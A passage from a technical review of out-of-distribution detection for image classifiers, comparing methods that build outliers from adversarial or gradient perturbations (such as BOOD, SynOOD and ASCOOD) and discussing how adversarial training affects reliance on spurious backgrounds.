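Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, wanted to detect attacks rather than unknown classes. They found that a statistical test could distinguish a batch of adversarial examples from the training data, often with only 50 examples. Such a test cannot say which image in a batch is adversarial, so they also added an "outlier" class to the classifier:

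1. Train an ordinary classifier and compute adversarial examples of its training images.
2. Train a new classifier on batches in which two thirds of the images are originals with their usual labels and one third are adversarial examples labelled "outlier".
3. Reject any input that the new classifier assigns to the outlier class.

ATOM later used the same kind of extra class for web images.

A handwritten-digit classifier trained on FGSM examples with ε = 0.275 flagged 99.93% of new FGSM examples with ε = 0.3. Its accuracy on clean digits was 98.0% to 98.8%, compared with 99.2% for the original classifier. But it flagged only 9.63% of examples from JSMA, an attack that changes a limited number of pixels, and mislabelled the rest. A classifier trained on JSMA examples generalized better to the other attack, flagging 96.6% of FGSM examples with ε = 0.275.

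The FGSM classifier had apparently learned the pattern left by one attack, much as the classifier of Hendrycks and colleagues memorised its noise outliers. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) similarly criticises the method for needing data about an attack in advance, and notes that the tests used small models with few classes. Grosse and colleagues also acknowledge later work showing that stronger, optimisation-based attacks defeat the method.

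### Tuning the Mahalanobis detector on FGSM examples

Adversarial examples can also help choose a detector's settings without changing the classifier. Lee and colleagues, who proposed the Mahalanobis score, compute it at several layers of the network and add up the results:

Σ_ℓ α_ℓ M_ℓ(x)

Before scoring an image, the detector perturbs it to raise its score, as ODIN does. The step size and the layer weights α_ℓ need tuning. The weights are set by logistic regression, which needs negative examples as well as ID images. In the main version, the negatives are images from the OOD dataset used in the test. A real detector would not have these images, so the paper also tests a version that uses FGSM adversarial examples of ID images instead.

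The table gives FPR95 for a ResNet-34.

| ID data | OOD test set | Mahalanobis, tuned on OOD images | Mahalanobis, tuned on FGSM examples | ODIN, tuned on OOD images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 2.9% | 4.5% | 27.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 3.6% | 24.2% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 9.1% | 29.7% | 50.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 8.1% | 58.1% | 37.3% |

Lee and colleagues say that their detector beats ODIN even when theirs is tuned on FGSM examples and ODIN is tuned on real OOD images. This is true in most of their tests, but not in three of the four that use house numbers (SVHN) as the OOD images. FGSM examples are therefore a reasonable substitute for some kinds of OOD image but a poor one for others, and a developer without OOD images cannot tell which case applies.

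### Targets that depend on the size of the perturbation

Grosse and colleagues give every adversarial example the same label, however small the perturbation. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, use a target that changes gradually. For a training image of class y, PGD looks for the perturbation δ, within an ℓ∞ budget ε, that gives the highest confidence in any wrong class. The training target for the perturbed image is then a mixture of the correct label and a uniform distribution over the K classes:

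target = λ(δ) · label(y) + (1 − λ(δ)) · uniform

λ(δ) = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞ / ε))^ρ

They set ρ = 10, so the target probability of the correct class falls quickly as the perturbation grows. With ten classes, it is 1 for an unperturbed image, 0.41 at a tenth of the perturbation budget, and about 0.10, the uniform value, at half the budget. Half of each batch is unperturbed images, so the classifier still learns to classify them confidently.

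The classifier rejects inputs when its confidence is below a threshold, which is set to accept 99% of the clean images it classifies correctly. One test starts from random noise and uses PGD to raise the confidence. On CIFAR-10, ordinary adversarial training with the same half-and-half batches accepted 75.0% of these images, while the new method accepted none. The new method also had a lower error rate on accepted images under ℓ2 attacks, which were not used in training (52.2% compared with 98.4%). It did slightly worse against the ℓ∞ attack used in training, with an error rate of 68.4% compared with 62.7%.

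The noise images come closest to an OOD test in these main experiments, but some other detectors reject them easily. The Mahalanobis detector, for example, accepted only 2.4% of them. Photos of unknown classes would better test whether low confidence extends beyond perturbed training images.

### BOOD: crossing a boundary in feature space

Liao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BOOD*, perturb an image's features instead of its pixels, then turn the result into a new picture. The picture comes from Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text by gradually removing noise. The method has five steps:

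1. Train an image encoder whose features match the text embeddings of the class names, so that Stable Diffusion can use an image feature in place of a word.
2. For each training image, count the gradient steps needed to change the predicted class, up to a maximum of 100. Keep the 5% of features that need the fewest.
3. Push each of these features until the prediction changes, then take two more steps.
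4. Put the new feature where the class name would go in a prompt such as "A picture of [class]", and generate 1,000 images per class.
5. Train a classifier on the ID images, with an extra loss that teaches it to separate ID images from generated ones by their energy.

Each gradient step on a feature z raises the classification loss l for its own class y:

z ← z + α · sign(∇_z l(f(z), y))

Here f is the classifier on the encoder's features, and the step size α is 0.015. Liao and colleagues compare BOOD with DreamOOD, an earlier method that samples unlikely points in the same kind of feature space and decodes them the same way. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Each cell gives average FPR95, then AUROC.

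| Method | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 80.15% / 76.45% | 48.08% / 90.01% |
| Mahalanobis | 68.45% / 80.92% | 80.55% / 72.42% |
| KNN | 74.25% / 79.51% | 41.38% / 91.20% |
| DreamOOD | 40.31% / 90.15% | 38.76% / 92.02% |
| BOOD | 10.67% / 97.42% | 35.37% / 92.44% |

BOOD improves on DreamOOD by a very large margin on CIFAR-100 but by only 3.4 points of FPR95 on ImageNet-100. On NINCO, the hand-checked test set, BOOD's FPR95 was 54.37%, compared with 57.08% for DreamOOD. BOOD's accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 78.03%, compared with 79.04% for ordinary training.

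The full procedure took about 16.7 hours, almost the same as DreamOOD. Generating the images took 7.5 hours and training the final classifier took 8.5 hours, while selecting and perturbing the features took only about six minutes.

### How much the gradient steps contribute

Liao and colleagues also trained detectors on outliers made in other ways, with CIFAR-100 as the ID data:

| Features used to generate the outliers | FPR95 | AUROC |
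|---|---|---|
| Near the boundary, unperturbed | 99.61% | 7.83% |
| Chosen at random, pushed across the boundary | 44.26% | 89.79% |
| Moved away from the class average | 40.51% | 91.63% |
| Perturbed with Gaussian noise | 18.99% | 95.04% |
| Near the boundary, pushed across it (BOOD) | 10.67% | 97.42% |

In the first row, the "outliers" belong to the trained classes. The AUROC of 7.83% means that the detector usually ranked real ID photos as less ID-like than OOD photos, so it had learned to reject the classes themselves. If it had only learned to recognise generated images, it would have scored real ID and OOD photos similarly, and the AUROC would have been closer to 50%.

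The choice of starting feature makes a large difference, which is surprising because randomly chosen features also end up just past a boundary. Liao and colleagues say features near the boundary are more sensitive to perturbation. Taking many steps may also move a feature into a region that Stable Diffusion cannot decode into a useful image.

Gaussian noise does much better than DreamOOD, and the gradient steps lower FPR95 by a further 8.3 points. As with AOE on CIFAR-100, random noise provides much of the benefit, but the gradient adds to it. The comparison would be more informative if the size of the noise were reported and matched to that of the gradient perturbation.

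### SynOOD: replacing the object with its surroundings

*Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents SynOOD, a method that also generates outliers close to the ID data but starts from the content of a photo. LLaVA, a language model that accepts images, lists everything in the photo except the main object. For a photo of a panda, the list might be bamboo, leaves, a tourist and a railing. A diffusion model then partly redraws the photo with this list as its prompt, so that the surroundings replace the panda.

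The gradient has a smaller role than in BOOD. A ResNet-50 computes the energy of the new image, and the method uses the gradient of that energy to adjust the diffusion model's random starting noise, repeating this three times. According to the paper, the gradient helps move the image away from its original subject, but the printed formula lowers the energy, which makes the image more ID-like. If the formula is right, the prompt removes the object and the gradient moves the result back towards the ID data, as AOE does with its generated outliers.

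SynOOD uses the images to adjust NegLabel, a CLIP detector that compares a photo with the class names and with thousands of "negative labels", which are words for things outside the trained classes. The table gives FPR95 with all 1,000 ImageNet classes as ID.

| OOD test set | NegLabel | SynOOD |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 1.91% | 1.57% |
| SUN (scenes) | 20.53% | 20.46% |
| Places (scenes) | 35.59% | 12.12% |
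| Textures | 43.56% | 22.94% |
| Average | 25.40% | 14.27% |

The best other method in the paper's comparison averaged 17.51%. On OpenOOD's harder test sets, which resemble the ID data, SynOOD's FPR95 was still 71.68%, compared with 74.74% for NegLabel. BOOD and SynOOD are hard to compare directly because they use different ID classes and networks.

Generating images from the negative labels alone raised average FPR95 from 14.27% to 21.93%. This change removes both the original photo and the gradient, so the comparison doesn't show what the gradient contributes. Redrawing the same photos without the energy step would show that.

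The result on Places is suspiciously good. Bitterwolf and colleagues found an ImageNet object in 59.5% of the Places photos they inspected. If the photos in this test are similar, SynOOD, which accepts only 12.12% of them, must reject at least about four fifths of those that contain an ImageNet object. This could be because many of the objects are small, but SynOOD could also have learned to reject scenes in general. That would not explain why its results barely improved on SUN, which also consists of scenes.

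### When the step lands in another class

An ordinary classifier assigns every input to one of its classes, so an input pushed out of one class always enters another. An adversarial example meant as an outlier can therefore be an ordinary member of another class, as the two-feature classifier, logit = 1 · bird + 2 · background, shows. A waterbird on water has both features at +1, and a sign-gradient step lowers both equally. After a decrease of 1, both features are zero and the input is on the boundary. It shows neither a bird nor a background, so it is a reasonable outlier. After a decrease of 2, both features are −1, and the input is an ordinary landbird on land.

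BOOD's main safeguard is to stop two steps after the prediction changes. Liao and colleagues tried values from 0 to 5 and found that two worked best, and they warn that more steps can push a feature into the ID region. The right number probably varies between classes. CIFAR-100 has separate classes for maple and oak trees, and a feature halfway between them might decode into a normal tree. The selection rule as written also favours training images that the classifier already mislabels, since they need no steps. BOOD does not check whether a generated image shows a trained class, although its good results suggest that most generated images do not show one.

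SynOOD avoids the problem differently, by prompting for a picture without the main object. But LLaVA leaves out only that object, and the surroundings may include something from another of the 1,000 classes. In one of the paper's examples, lipsticks become flowers, and "daisy" is an ImageNet class. Li and colleagues show examples of the generated images but do not count how many still contain an object from a trained class.

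The earlier methods face this problem to different degrees. Grosse and colleagues accept that an adversarial example still belongs to its original class, so their outlier class contains valid digits with a perturbation added. Lee and colleagues never train their classifier on the adversarial examples, so an unsuitable example can only lead to poor settings.

Stutz and colleagues analyse an extreme case in which two images of different classes lie within one perturbation budget of each other, so that perturbing either image can produce the other. Ordinary adversarial training then rewards high confidence in both classes for the same image, and the best possible classifier gets the rarer image wrong. With their gradual target, the best classifier labels both correctly. But if the two images are equally common, its confidence in each label is only 75%, because half of the training signal pushes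 it towards uncertainty. A detector that uses confidence may therefore reject a genuine member of a class even when the classifier labels it correctly.

### If the step changes only the background

None of the five papers reports a test on spurious OOD inputs. Some test sets contain scenes, but nobody chose those scenes to match the usual background of a trained class.

Outliers near a boundary may not include the most important spurious inputs. In the two-feature example, empty water is well inside the "waterbird" region, so if a classifier relies heavily on water, a search along the boundary between waterbirds and landbirds will not find it.

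It may find real birds instead. Suppose the steps change only the background of a waterbird on water, from +1 to −1. The prediction changes to "landbird", but the new image shows a waterbird on land, which is a valid ID image. If outlier exposure then trains the classifier to be uncertain about this image, it lowers the background weight and raises the bird weight until the two are equal. With the sum of the weights fixed at 3, so that the training images keep their logits, both end at 1.5:

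| Input | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Empty water | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Waterbird on land | 0.73 | 0.50 |

Detection gets worse even though the classifier relies less on the background, because the gap between empty water and the real bird grows from 0.15 to 0.32. If a tenth of the ID test images were birds on unusual backgrounds, a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images would accept at least half of those birds, and therefore all the empty water.

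SynOOD should do better here, since its outliers are meant to keep the surroundings and remove the object. A picture of bamboo without a panda is a spurious OOD input, and training on unperturbed scenes of this kind lowered only the background weight in the earlier two-feature example. Spurious ImageNet would suit a test of this, because all its classes are among SynOOD's ID classes. Comparing NegLabel with SynOOD, with and without the energy step, would show whether any improvement comes from the prompt or from the gradient.

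## ASCOOD: outliers made by adding the gradient to training images

ASCOOD also turns training images into outliers, but unlike the methods in the previous section, it has been tested on spurious OOD inputs. Regmi introduced it in *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data*, which reports results on empty scenes from Waterbirds and bald men from CelebA. Adding a gradient to a photo of a waterbird is meant to destroy the bird and leave the water mostly intact. If this works, a developer can make spurious outliers without an image generator or outside data.

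### From training image to outlier

For each batch of training images, ASCOOD takes four steps:

1. Compute the gradient G of the true class's logit with respect to the image, using the classifier as it currently stands.
2. Optionally keep only the largest entries of G by absolute value, such as the top 10%, and set the rest to zero.
3. Multiply the gradient by a step size α and add it to the image.
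4. Train the classifier to label the original image correctly and to give every class the same probability on the new image.

For an image x of class y, the outlier is

x′ = x + α · G, with G = ∇ₓ f_y(x)

Unlike FGSM and ODIN, ASCOOD uses the gradient itself and not just its sign, so a pixel value with a larger entry changes more.

For a small α, the step raises the true-class logit by about α times the squared length of G. An ordinary attack instead lowers this logit so that the classifier makes a mistake. Regmi argues that a large enough step destroys the core feature whether one adds or subtracts the gradient. Subtracting also lowers the logit, so the classifier tends to be uncertain about the new image already and learns little from it. Adding should produce a harder outlier, because the classifier stays confident about an image that no longer shows the class. AOE raises the logits of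 its generated outliers for a similar reason.

This argument holds only if the step is large enough to destroy the bird in the image but small enough that the logit still rises. The formula for the logit is valid only for small steps. On Waterbirds, α started at 300 and fell to 30 during training. Recording the logit before and after the step would show whether it still rises at these values of α.

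The training loss, with U for the uniform distribution over the K classes, is

−log p(y | x) + λ · KL( p(· | x′) ‖ U )

The paper gives the derivative of the KL term with respect to the logit of class c as p(c | x′) − 1/K. That is the derivative of the outlier exposure loss, which has U and the prediction in the opposite order from the printed KL term. With two classes and a confidence of 0.99 on the outlier, the derivative for the top logit is 0.49 under the outlier exposure loss but only about 0.05 under the printed loss. The mismatch matters most for confident outliers, which ASCOOD tries to make.

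ASCOOD also standardises the features h(x) before the final layer. It subtracts the mean of the image's m feature values, divides by their standard deviation, and multiplies by a constant σ. Every image's feature vector then has length σ√(m − 1), so the network can't become more confident by making all its features larger. Regmi expects this to stop the outlier term from dominating the loss, although the final layer's weights can still grow.

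### The headline results

Regmi compared ASCOOD with more than 30 other methods. In the Car and Aircraft tests, the OOD images show models of car or aircraft that were left out of training. The table gives FPR95, then AUROC, and the last column shows the other method with the lowest FPR95.

| ID data | OOD images | ASCOOD | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Empty scenes | 11.37% / 97.48% | 31.71% / 88.35% |
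| CelebA | Bald men | 42.62% / 86.50% | 50.38% / 85.35% |
| Car | Held-out car models | 40.76% / 91.86% | 42.04% / 90.19% |
| Aircraft | Held-out aircraft models | 47.94% / 89.75% | 50.81% / 86.41% |
| CIFAR-100 | Five ordinary test sets | 29.90% / 91.35% | 35.57% / 88.09% |
| CIFAR-10 | Five ordinary test sets | 7.69% / 98.32% | 12.80% / 96.36% |

ASCOOD's accuracy on ID images stayed within about 0.6 points of ordinary training on Waterbirds, CelebA and both CIFAR datasets, and was more than a point higher on Car and Aircraft. Its lead in FPR95 on Aircraft is smaller than the 5.4-point spread reported between its runs. The best competing method on Car was trained with external scene photos, which ASCOOD doesn't need.

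On ImageNet-100, ASCOOD beats every other method listed in the main paper, with an average FPR95 of 23.12% and an AUROC of 94.02%. The longer table in the supplement also includes NPOS, which makes outliers in feature space and did better than ASCOOD, with an FPR95 of 16.84% and an AUROC of 95.93%.

The paper describes a lower FPR95 as meaning that fewer ID images are misclassified as OOD. This suggests that it follows Hendrycks and colleagues in treating OOD images as the positive class, so these FPR95 figures are best compared only with one another.

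AUROC allows a rough comparison with Zohrabi and colleagues, who also used Waterbirds with a correlation of 0.9. In their tests, KNN reached an AUROC of 98.6% on a pretrained ResNet-50 with no further training, compared with 97.48% for ASCOOD on a ResNet-18. The different networks may explain the gap. But Regmi doesn't compare ASCOOD with plain KNN, so the results don't show that a developer with a good pretrained network needs ASCOOD's outliers for this test.

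### How much the detection score contributes

The headline results for Waterbirds and CelebA combine ASCOOD's training with ODIN's perturbed score. For these datasets, Regmi used validation OOD images to choose among seven ODIN step sizes, whereas OpenOOD tries two.

ODIN does badly here without ASCOOD's training. An earlier version of the work, by Regmi (2024), in *Going Beyond Conventional OOD Detection*, gives it an FPR95 of 100% on both spurious tests, with AUROCs of 84.88% and 71.20%. Using maximum softmax probability for both classifiers separates the effect of training from that of the score:

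| Training and score | Waterbirds, empty scenes | Waterbirds, ordinary OOD | CelebA, bald men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, maximum softmax probability | 60.41% / 77.18% | 50.87% / 79.84% | 56.00% / 82.53% |
| ASCOOD, maximum softmax probability | 24.11% / 90.75% | 20.36% / 93.00% | 49.56% / 83.30% |
| ASCOOD, ODIN | 11.37% / 97.48% | 10.02% / 98.04% | 42.62% / 86.50% |

Training accounts for about three quarters of the total drop in FPR95 on Waterbirds and about half on CelebA, where it raises AUROC by less than a point.

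The training also helps almost as much on ordinary OOD photos as on empty scenes. With maximum softmax probability, FPR95 on Waterbirds falls by about 31 points for ordinary photos and 36 for empty scenes. If ASCOOD worked mainly by making the classifier rely less on the background, the difference would probably be larger. The classifier may instead have become less confident on unfamiliar images in general.

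### How much comes from standardised features

Regmi compared standardised with unstandardised features only on Car and Aircraft. The table also includes an ordinary classifier. All results for a given dataset use the same detection score, but the choice of score differs between datasets.

| Training | Car | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56.25% / 86.77% | 52.23% / 85.13% |
| Gradient outliers, unstandardised features | 54.89% / 90.21% | 55.21% / 88.73% |
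| Gradient outliers, standardised features | 40.76% / 91.86% | 47.94% / 89.75% |

The outliers provide most of the gain in AUROC, but nearly all of the gain in FPR95 comes after standardising the features. On Aircraft, the outliers without standardisation raised FPR95. Scaling each feature vector to length 1 helped much less than standardisation, with an FPR95 of 51.86% on Car and 54.30% on Aircraft. On CIFAR-100, where the outliers came from shuffled pixels, length scaling gave an FPR95 of 40.81%, compared with 29.90% for standardisation.

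These experiments don't include a classifier with standardised features and no outliers, so they can't show whether the two parts depend on each other. They also don't show how much standardisation contributes on Waterbirds and CelebA.

### Which outliers produced the headline figures

Only some of the main results come from adding the gradient. According to the supplement, Regmi added it for Waterbirds, Car, Aircraft and ImageNet-100, but used Gaussian noise for CelebA. For the CIFAR datasets, Regmi shuffled pixels within each image, chosen at random for CIFAR-10 and with the help of the gradient for CIFAR-100.

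The supplement tests all four kinds of outlier on four of the datasets. The table shows the setting with the lowest FPR95 for each.

| Outliers | Waterbirds, spurious | CelebA, spurious | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient added | 11.37% / 97.48% | 46.61% / 84.12% | 9.28% / 98.00% | 39.23% / 88.31% |
| Gradient-chosen pixels shuffled | 13.21% / 97.43% | 47.27% / 85.37% | 7.84% / 98.31% | 29.90% / 91.35% |
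| Random pixels shuffled | 19.48% / 96.49% | 52.79% / 84.77% | 7.69% / 98.32% | 34.15% / 89.13% |
| Gaussian noise | 36.48% / 89.89% | 42.62% / 86.50% | 8.61% / 98.10% | 42.64% / 88.33% |

Adding the gradient ranks first only in the Waterbirds column, and only with a decreasing step size α. With a fixed α, its best FPR95 was 15.93%, at α = 100, compared with 35.73% at α = 10. Using the gradient to choose 5% of the pixels and shuffling them gave 13.21% without a schedule.

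Shuffling 5% of the pixels at random also improves detection on Waterbirds. It reached an AUROC of 96.49%, compared with 84.88% for an ordinary classifier with ODIN. This gain is about nine tenths of the one from adding the gradient. Part of it may come from tuning the step size, since the ordinary classifier had fewer step sizes to choose from. Still, most of the benefit doesn't depend on knowing where the gradient is large or which way it points.

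Noise performs worst on Waterbirds and best on CelebA. Regmi suggests that useful outliers on Waterbirds need to keep the background, which noise spoils. Regmi's explanation for CelebA is that noisy training images are still challenging outliers. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why noise beats the gradient on the CelebA spurious test and loses by 25 points on the Waterbirds one.

On CIFAR-100, adding the gradient was worse than shuffling random pixels. Regmi hypothesizes that the classifier, which is only about 77% accurate, gives less reliable gradients.

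Noise is also an imperfect control for the gradient's direction, because it changes every pixel and may differ in size from the gradient step. A closer control would keep the size of every gradient entry but randomize its sign. If the resulting outliers worked equally well, the benefit would come from the perturbation's location and size, not its adversarial direction.

### Adding or subtracting the gradient

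Regmi claims to be the first to show empirically that adding the gradient makes effective outliers and subtracting it does not. The evidence comes from Car and Aircraft:

| Outliers | Car | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient added | 40.76% / 91.86% | 47.94% / 89.75% |
| Gradient subtracted | 60.20% / 86.27% | 50.15% / 83.64% |
| Gradient-chosen pixels shuffled | 63.84% / 85.38% | 47.98% / 83.87% |

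On Car, adding was much better by both measures. On Aircraft, its AUROC was about 6 points higher, but the three FPR95 values were too close to separate, given a spread of 2 to 5 points between runs. Adding also gave better ID accuracy than subtracting, by 0.6 points on Car and 2.2 on Aircraft. On ordinary OOD photos, however, subtracting had the lower FPR95 for Car, at 2.00% compared with 4.28% for adding.

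The sign matters for telling one car model from another. The supplement has no matching test on Waterbirds or CelebA, so it is unknown whether the sign also matters for images of empty water.

It is also unclear whether the Car and Aircraft results support Regmi's explanation for them. The step size in this comparison was 0.1, while on Waterbirds it fell from 300 to 30. These numbers aren't directly comparable because gradients differ in scale between networks. But in a two-dimensional plot of the Waterbirds features, outliers made with α = 1 overlapped heavily with the training images, while those made with α = 300 were clearly separate. If a step of 0.1 leaves the car recognisable, the benefit can't come from destroying its core features. The classifier may instead learn that a faint pattern which raises the logit is not evidence for the class. Showing people the outliers and asking them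 to name the car model would help decide between these explanations.

### Does the gradient fall on the bird?

Like i-ODIN, ASCOOD relies on Regmi's assumption that gradients are larger on core pixels than elsewhere. This assumption is most doubtful when a classifier relies on spurious features, which is also when the method would be most useful. For example, if a classifier relies on water to recognize waterbirds, small changes to the water may strongly affect the "waterbird" logit, so the gradient may be large on the water pixels.

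Regmi acknowledges that gradients are unreliable early in training, and therefore starts with a large α on Waterbirds and reduces it later. As the classifier becomes more accurate, its gradients are supposed to fall on the bird. But high accuracy is weak evidence that they do, because when 90% of the birds appear on their usual background, a classifier that uses only the background is already 90% accurate on such images.

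The paper's direct evidence consists of example images from late in training, in which the birds look altered. The paper does not measure how much of the gradient lies inside the birds' outlines.

The supplement offers indirect evidence from shuffling. On Waterbirds, gradient-chosen pixels gave better outliers than the same number of random ones:

| Share of pixels shuffled | Chosen with the gradient, FPR95 | Chosen at random, FPR95 |
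|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.21% | 19.48% |
| 10% | 14.80% | 24.32% |
| 20% | 20.91% | 30.23% |
| 30% | 28.02% | 32.43% |

Pixels chosen by the gradient are more useful than pixels chosen at random. This could be because they are on the bird, or only because they are close together. Swapping random pixels scatters errors across the whole photo, including the background, while swapping pixels within one small area leaves the rest untouched. Shuffling the pixels in a randomly placed patch of the same size would test whether closeness explains the difference.

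The shuffling results are also harder to interpret because they concern a different set of pixels from the one that ASCOOD changes when it adds the gradient. To choose pixels for shuffling, Regmi sums exp(G) over the three colour channels and picks those with the highest totals. For small gradients exp(G) is about 1 + G, so a pixel with a large negative gradient ranks at the bottom, although the masking in step 2 would keep it.

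On CelebA, gradient-chosen pixels also did better when 5% of pixels were shuffled, with an FPR95 of 47.27% compared with 52.79%. At 20% and 30%, the two methods have identical results to two decimal places, including the spread between runs. This looks like a copying error, since identical results would make sense if both methods had shuffled every pixel, but not when they shuffled only 20% or 30%.

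Masking gives little evidence of where the large gradient entries lie either. With the falling step size on Waterbirds, keeping the top 10% of gradient entries gave an FPR95 of 11.37%, and keeping all of them gave 13.92%. With α fixed at 30, the figures were 17.26% and 17.29%. Regmi infers from this that the large entries already lie on the bird, so the others hardly matter, but the result would be the same if the large entries lay on the water.

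### The step in the two-feature classifier

The two-feature classifier, logit = 1 · bird + 2 · background, shows how much the outlier depends on where the gradient is taken. For a waterbird on water, both features equal 1 and the gradient is (1, 2). If the background is measured in units ten times finer, the gradient is (1, 0.2). The table shows the results of a step with α = 1, converted back to the original units so that 1 always means the normal amount of bird or water.

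| Step | Original units: bird, background | Finer units: bird, background |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Add the gradient | 2, 3 | 2, 1.02 |
| Add only its larger entry | 1, 3 | 2, 1 |
| Subtract the gradient | 0, −1 | 0, 0.98 |

In the original units, adding the gradient changes the background most, and masking leaves the bird unchanged. In the finer units, the bird changes most, as Regmi assumes, but the step doubles the bird feature instead of removing it. Subtracting the gradient in the finer units removes the bird and leaves the water almost normal, which is nearly the photo of empty water that ASCOOD is meant to produce.

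Training on these outliers has different effects too. Suppose the sum of the two weights stays at 3, so that the training images keep their logits. A uniform target pushes the outlier's logit towards zero:

- For the outlier (2, 3), the logit is 6 plus the background weight, so training lowers the background weight.
- For the outlier (2, 1.02), the logit is 3.06 plus 0.98 times the bird weight, so training lowers the bird weight and the classifier relies more on the background.
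- For both outliers made by subtraction, the size of the logit depends only on the background weight, so training lowers that weight.

In this linear example, subtracting the gradient helps whether or not Regmi's assumption about its location is true, while adding it helps only if the assumption is false. However, a larger subtraction could fail, because with α = 2 in the finer units it turns the waterbird into a landbird on water, which is a valid ID image.

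In real images, unlike in the example, a large change to the bird's pixels can make it unrecognisable whether the gradient is added or subtracted. This depends on the network. The results of Kaur and colleagues suggest that adding the gradient of a robust classifier might draw a clearer bird, while adding that of an ordinary classifier is more likely to cover it with noise. ASCOOD uses an ordinary classifier, so large steps could plausibly destroy the bird. The example still gives a reason to test subtraction on Waterbirds, where its effect could differ from that on Car.

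### Removing the object instead

Kirby and BackMix also make outliers by removing the core feature from training images. Regmi describes them as using an image's background along with inpainting, which fills in a missing region to match its surroundings. In the two-feature example, perfect removal would give the outlier (0, 1), an ordinary photo of empty water. Training on it would lower only the background weight. SynOOD uses a text prompt that is meant to produce a similar picture.

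These methods still have to locate the object, and a poor estimate would leave part of the bird in the picture or paint over the lake. If the estimate came from the classifier's gradients, it would have the same weakness as ASCOOD's mask.

Regmi argues that adding the gradient is better than removal because it destroys the core feature and also makes the outlier challenging, but the comparison doesn't include Kirby or BackMix. The closest test shuffles pixels, which disrupts the object without deliberately raising the logit. On Waterbirds, shuffling reached an AUROC of 97.43%, compared with 97.48% for adding the gradient. Raising the logit seems to add little on the one spurious test where the gradient method came first.

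All of these figures come from Regmi's own experiments, but the 2024 version links to the code, so other researchers can run the missing comparisons. The outline of every bird in Waterbirds is known, so they could paint out the birds exactly and train on the resulting images with the same loss and standardised features. The test would favour removal, because its empty scenes would closely resemble the painted-out photos. A fairer comparison would also include photos of boats or people on the water, which have familiar backgrounds but are less like the outlier images used in training.

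## Adversarial training as a remedy: effects on spurious reliance and on detection

ASCOOD perturbs a photo of a waterbird and trains the classifier to be uncertain about the result. Adversarial training also perturbs the photo but keeps the label "waterbird". If the perturbation mainly changes the water, the classifier still has to recognise the bird, so it should learn to rely less on the water. A detector that uses this classifier might then stop accepting photos of empty water as in-distribution.

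This reasoning combines a claim about generalisation with a claim about detection. A classifier generalises well if it correctly labels a waterbird on land, whereas a detector works well if it flags a photo that contains no bird. Papers on generalisation also use the term "out-of-distribution", but their test images belong to the trained classes and differ only in style or setting.

### The case for adversarial training

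*Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization by Adversarial Training with Structured Priors* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) argues that training a model against adversarial noise should also help it handle changed backgrounds, because both disturb spurious features. The paper's first test gave little support for this. On four datasets with shifts in style or setting, adversarial training raised average accuracy only from 71.1% to 71.2%. On NICO, which has photos of objects in varied settings, accuracy fell from 70.7% to 68.2%.

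They attribute the problem to the perturbations. Ordinary adversarial training computes a separate one for each image without distinguishing core features from spurious ones, and these perturbations are far smaller than a change of background. Allowing larger perturbations didn't help, because accuracy on NICO dropped sharply. Accuracy dropped less when all the images in a domain, a group of training images with a common style or setting, received the same perturbation.

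A shared perturbation can't be tailored to each image's label, so it acts more like a change to the whole domain. Wang, Wang and colleagues add that backgrounds such as grass or snow recur within a domain and have a simple, repetitive structure. They propose two methods based on this idea:

- MAT learns a few perturbations for each domain, usually 5 to 20, and adds the same weighted average of them to every image.
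- LDAT learns one perturbation per domain and writes it as a product of two narrow matrices, δ = AB, which limits it to simple patterns.

The table gives test accuracy.

| Training | PACS | OfficeHome | VLCS | NICO | Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.7% | 62.1% | 74.4% | 73.2% | 28.1% |
| Adversarial, one perturbation per image | 82.6% | 62.1% | 76.2% | 69.7% | 29.1% |
| MAT | 82.3% | 64.5% | 74.6% | 74.2% | 65.4% |
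| LDAT | 82.6% | 61.0% | 75.3% | 74.4% | 52.5% |

MAT's large advantage comes almost entirely from Colored MNIST, where it gains 37 points over ordinary training, compared with an average of about 1 point on the other four datasets. In Colored MNIST, a digit's colour predicts which of two labels it has during training, and this relation reverses in the test. Wang, Wang and colleagues used the test domain to choose the settings for this dataset, and the result depends heavily on those settings. With 200 perturbations per domain, MAT's accuracy was only 34.9%.

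Ordinary adversarial training reached at most 29.1% accuracy on Colored MNIST, where guessing would give 50%, so the classifier still relied on colour. It also did worse than ordinary training on NICO. These two datasets most resemble the problem of a waterbird on land.

The paper also includes a theorem about a linear classifier with one core and one spurious feature. Under ordinary training, a lower bound on the classifier's reliance on the spurious feature rises with the strength of the spurious correlation. With a shared perturbation, and under certain conditions, the bound need not rise steadily. This removes one reason to expect heavy reliance, but a lower bound can't prove that reliance is small.

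### Why adversarial training can increase spurious reliance

Moayeri and colleagues argue that adversarial training can have the opposite effect. They analyse a linear regression in which the target Y depends only on the core features, while the spurious features are correlated with them. With weights θ and an attack budget ε in the ℓp norm, the training loss is

L(θ) = E[ max_{‖δ‖_p ≤ ε} (Y − ⟨X + δ, θ⟩)² ]

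For any one input, the worst perturbation increases the size of the error by ε‖θ‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. With normally distributed data, the loss becomes

L(θ) = c₂σ_θ² + (c₁σ_θ + ε‖θ‖_q)²

Here σ_θ² is the ordinary mean squared error, c₁ = √(2/π) and c₂ = 1 − c₁². Adversarial training therefore reduces ‖θ‖_q even though this somewhat increases the ordinary error, and using spurious features can help reduce ‖θ‖_q.

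Suppose a core feature and a spurious feature are almost always equal, so either one predicts Y about equally well. The table shows how far an attacker with a budget of 1 can move the prediction. An ℓ1 budget limits the sum of the absolute changes to the features.

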